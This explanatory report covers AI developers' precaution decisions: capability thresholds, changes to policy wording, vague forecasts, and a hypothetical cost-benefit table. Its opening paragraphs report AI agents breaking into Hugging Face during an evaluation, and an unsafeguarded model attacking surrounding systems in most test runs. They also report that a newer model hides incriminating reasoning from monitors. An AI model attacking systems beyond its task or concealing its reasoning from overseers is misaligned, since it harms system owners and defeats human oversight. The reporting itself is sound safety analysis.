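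OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while running a cyber evaluation. In a test based on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

However, one safeguard, OpenAI's monitoring of the model's written reasoning, may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

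### Known and novel weapons, 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

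Much of this decision depends on judgment. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model saturated many of Anthropic's tests. It adds that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy puts less weight on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. That is a reasonable response to saturated tests, but it makes decisions harder for outsiders to check because no single test score can show that they are wrong.

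The wording of CB-2 has changed too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that saved such a team a year of work without being able to replace its best scientist might have met the old wording and would probably not meet the new one. Forecasts of when models will reach CB-2 therefore need to specify the policy version.

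In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3, but thought the process for making such decisions was breaking down and was not on track to give a reliable answer for Opus 5.

### Forecasts that developers publish

Developers have given some warning before these decisions, but the warnings were too vague to score as forecasts. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it acknowledged that models in the near future might need stronger protections, and it applied them to its next major model. In November 2025, OpenAI said it expected its models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future", and it began treating one as High the following February.

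Both warnings were right, but neither included a date or a probability. "In the near future" would have been just as right if the model had arrived a year later. A more useful warning would have included probabilities, such as a 30 percent chance by the end of January, 60 percent by the end of April and 90 percent by the end of the year.

Another approach is to prepare for each new model as though it could have the capability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that by December OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity capability. Its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 to 76 percent in three months. This way, a developer doesn't need to forecast correctly when a model will reach that level, though it may add safeguards several releases too early.

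Barnett and Thiergart propose making forecasting part of regulation. Developers would have to publish the assumptions behind their tests, including the accuracy of their forecasts, and outside experts would review them. Development would stop if the assumptions were poorly justified, or if future systems were too likely to become dangerous before adequate security was in place.

### The case for and against precaution

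The best argument for acting early is that good evidence can take too long to get. OpenAI made its decision about ChatGPT agent three weeks after the first session of Active Site's laboratory trial. Waiting for the published result would have delayed the model by about seven months and still not given OpenAI a clear answer. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without strong safeguards. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit NTI, recommends the decision as an example for other developers.

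Early protection also gives a company practice. Anthropic wanted to develop and refine its safeguards before it needed them. A company can also loosen a filter later if it turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't reverse the harm from an attack.

These precautions have drawbacks, though. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Interrupting defenders can reduce safety if it leaves a flaw open longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that internal monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

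In biology, early restrictions may have had little benefit, since novices in the trial got little measurable help from the models of that period. Also, if a developer rates a model High as a precaution whenever tests can't rule the capability out, readers can't tell from the label whether the model has the capability or the tests are too limited.

Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is the most demanding form of precaution. They consider so many of those assumptions unjustified today that a strict regulator would probably have to halt work on the strongest models now. Someone who thinks the risk is catastrophic may accept a halt, but it would be far more disruptive than a filter that sometimes blocks harmless questions.

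### A worked example

The following hypothetical figures show how a developer could compare its options over one year. They include costs to the public as well as to the company.

- The chance that the model has the dangerous ability is 20 percent.
- If it does, releasing it without extra safeguards causes an average of $1 billion of harm a year.
- Safeguards prevent 80 percent of that harm and cost $60 million a year, including legitimate work they block.
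- The model is worth $400 million a year to the company and its users.
- A better test costs $2 million and gives a definite answer after six months. If the model lacks the ability, the developer then drops the safeguards.

| Choice | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release without extra safeguards | 0.2 × 1,000 | $200 million |
| Release with safeguards all year | 60 + 0.2 × 200 | $100 million |
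| Hold the model back for six months, test it, then decide | 200 + 2 + 26 | $228 million |
| Release with safeguards, test for six months, then decide | 50 + 2 + 26 | $78 million |

The 26 in the last two rows is the expected cost of the second half of the year. The developer has a 20 percent chance of needing safeguards, which would cost $30 million and leave $100 million of harm.

Releasing with safeguards and continuing to test is the cheapest choice in this example, and is close to what Anthropic did with Opus 4. But the example assumes a perfect test. If the result is as unclear as the first laboratory trial's, the developer keeps the safeguards and pays about $102 million.

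Safeguards are worth using whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above 7.5 percent (60 divided by 800). In the earlier table, that chance was 2 percent after the model failed the good test, which would justify release without safeguards. After it failed the weak test, the chance was still 15 percent, so safeguards would be worth using.

The estimate of harm matters even more. A sceptic who puts it at $100 million a year would want safeguards only if the chance were above 75 percent. If the estimated harm is more than $8.5 billion a year, holding the model back during the test becomes cheaper than releasing it with safeguards. Righetti estimated the harm in his epidemic scenario at about $100 billion a year. However, holding back one company's model prevents much less harm if a rival releases an equally capable one in the meantime.
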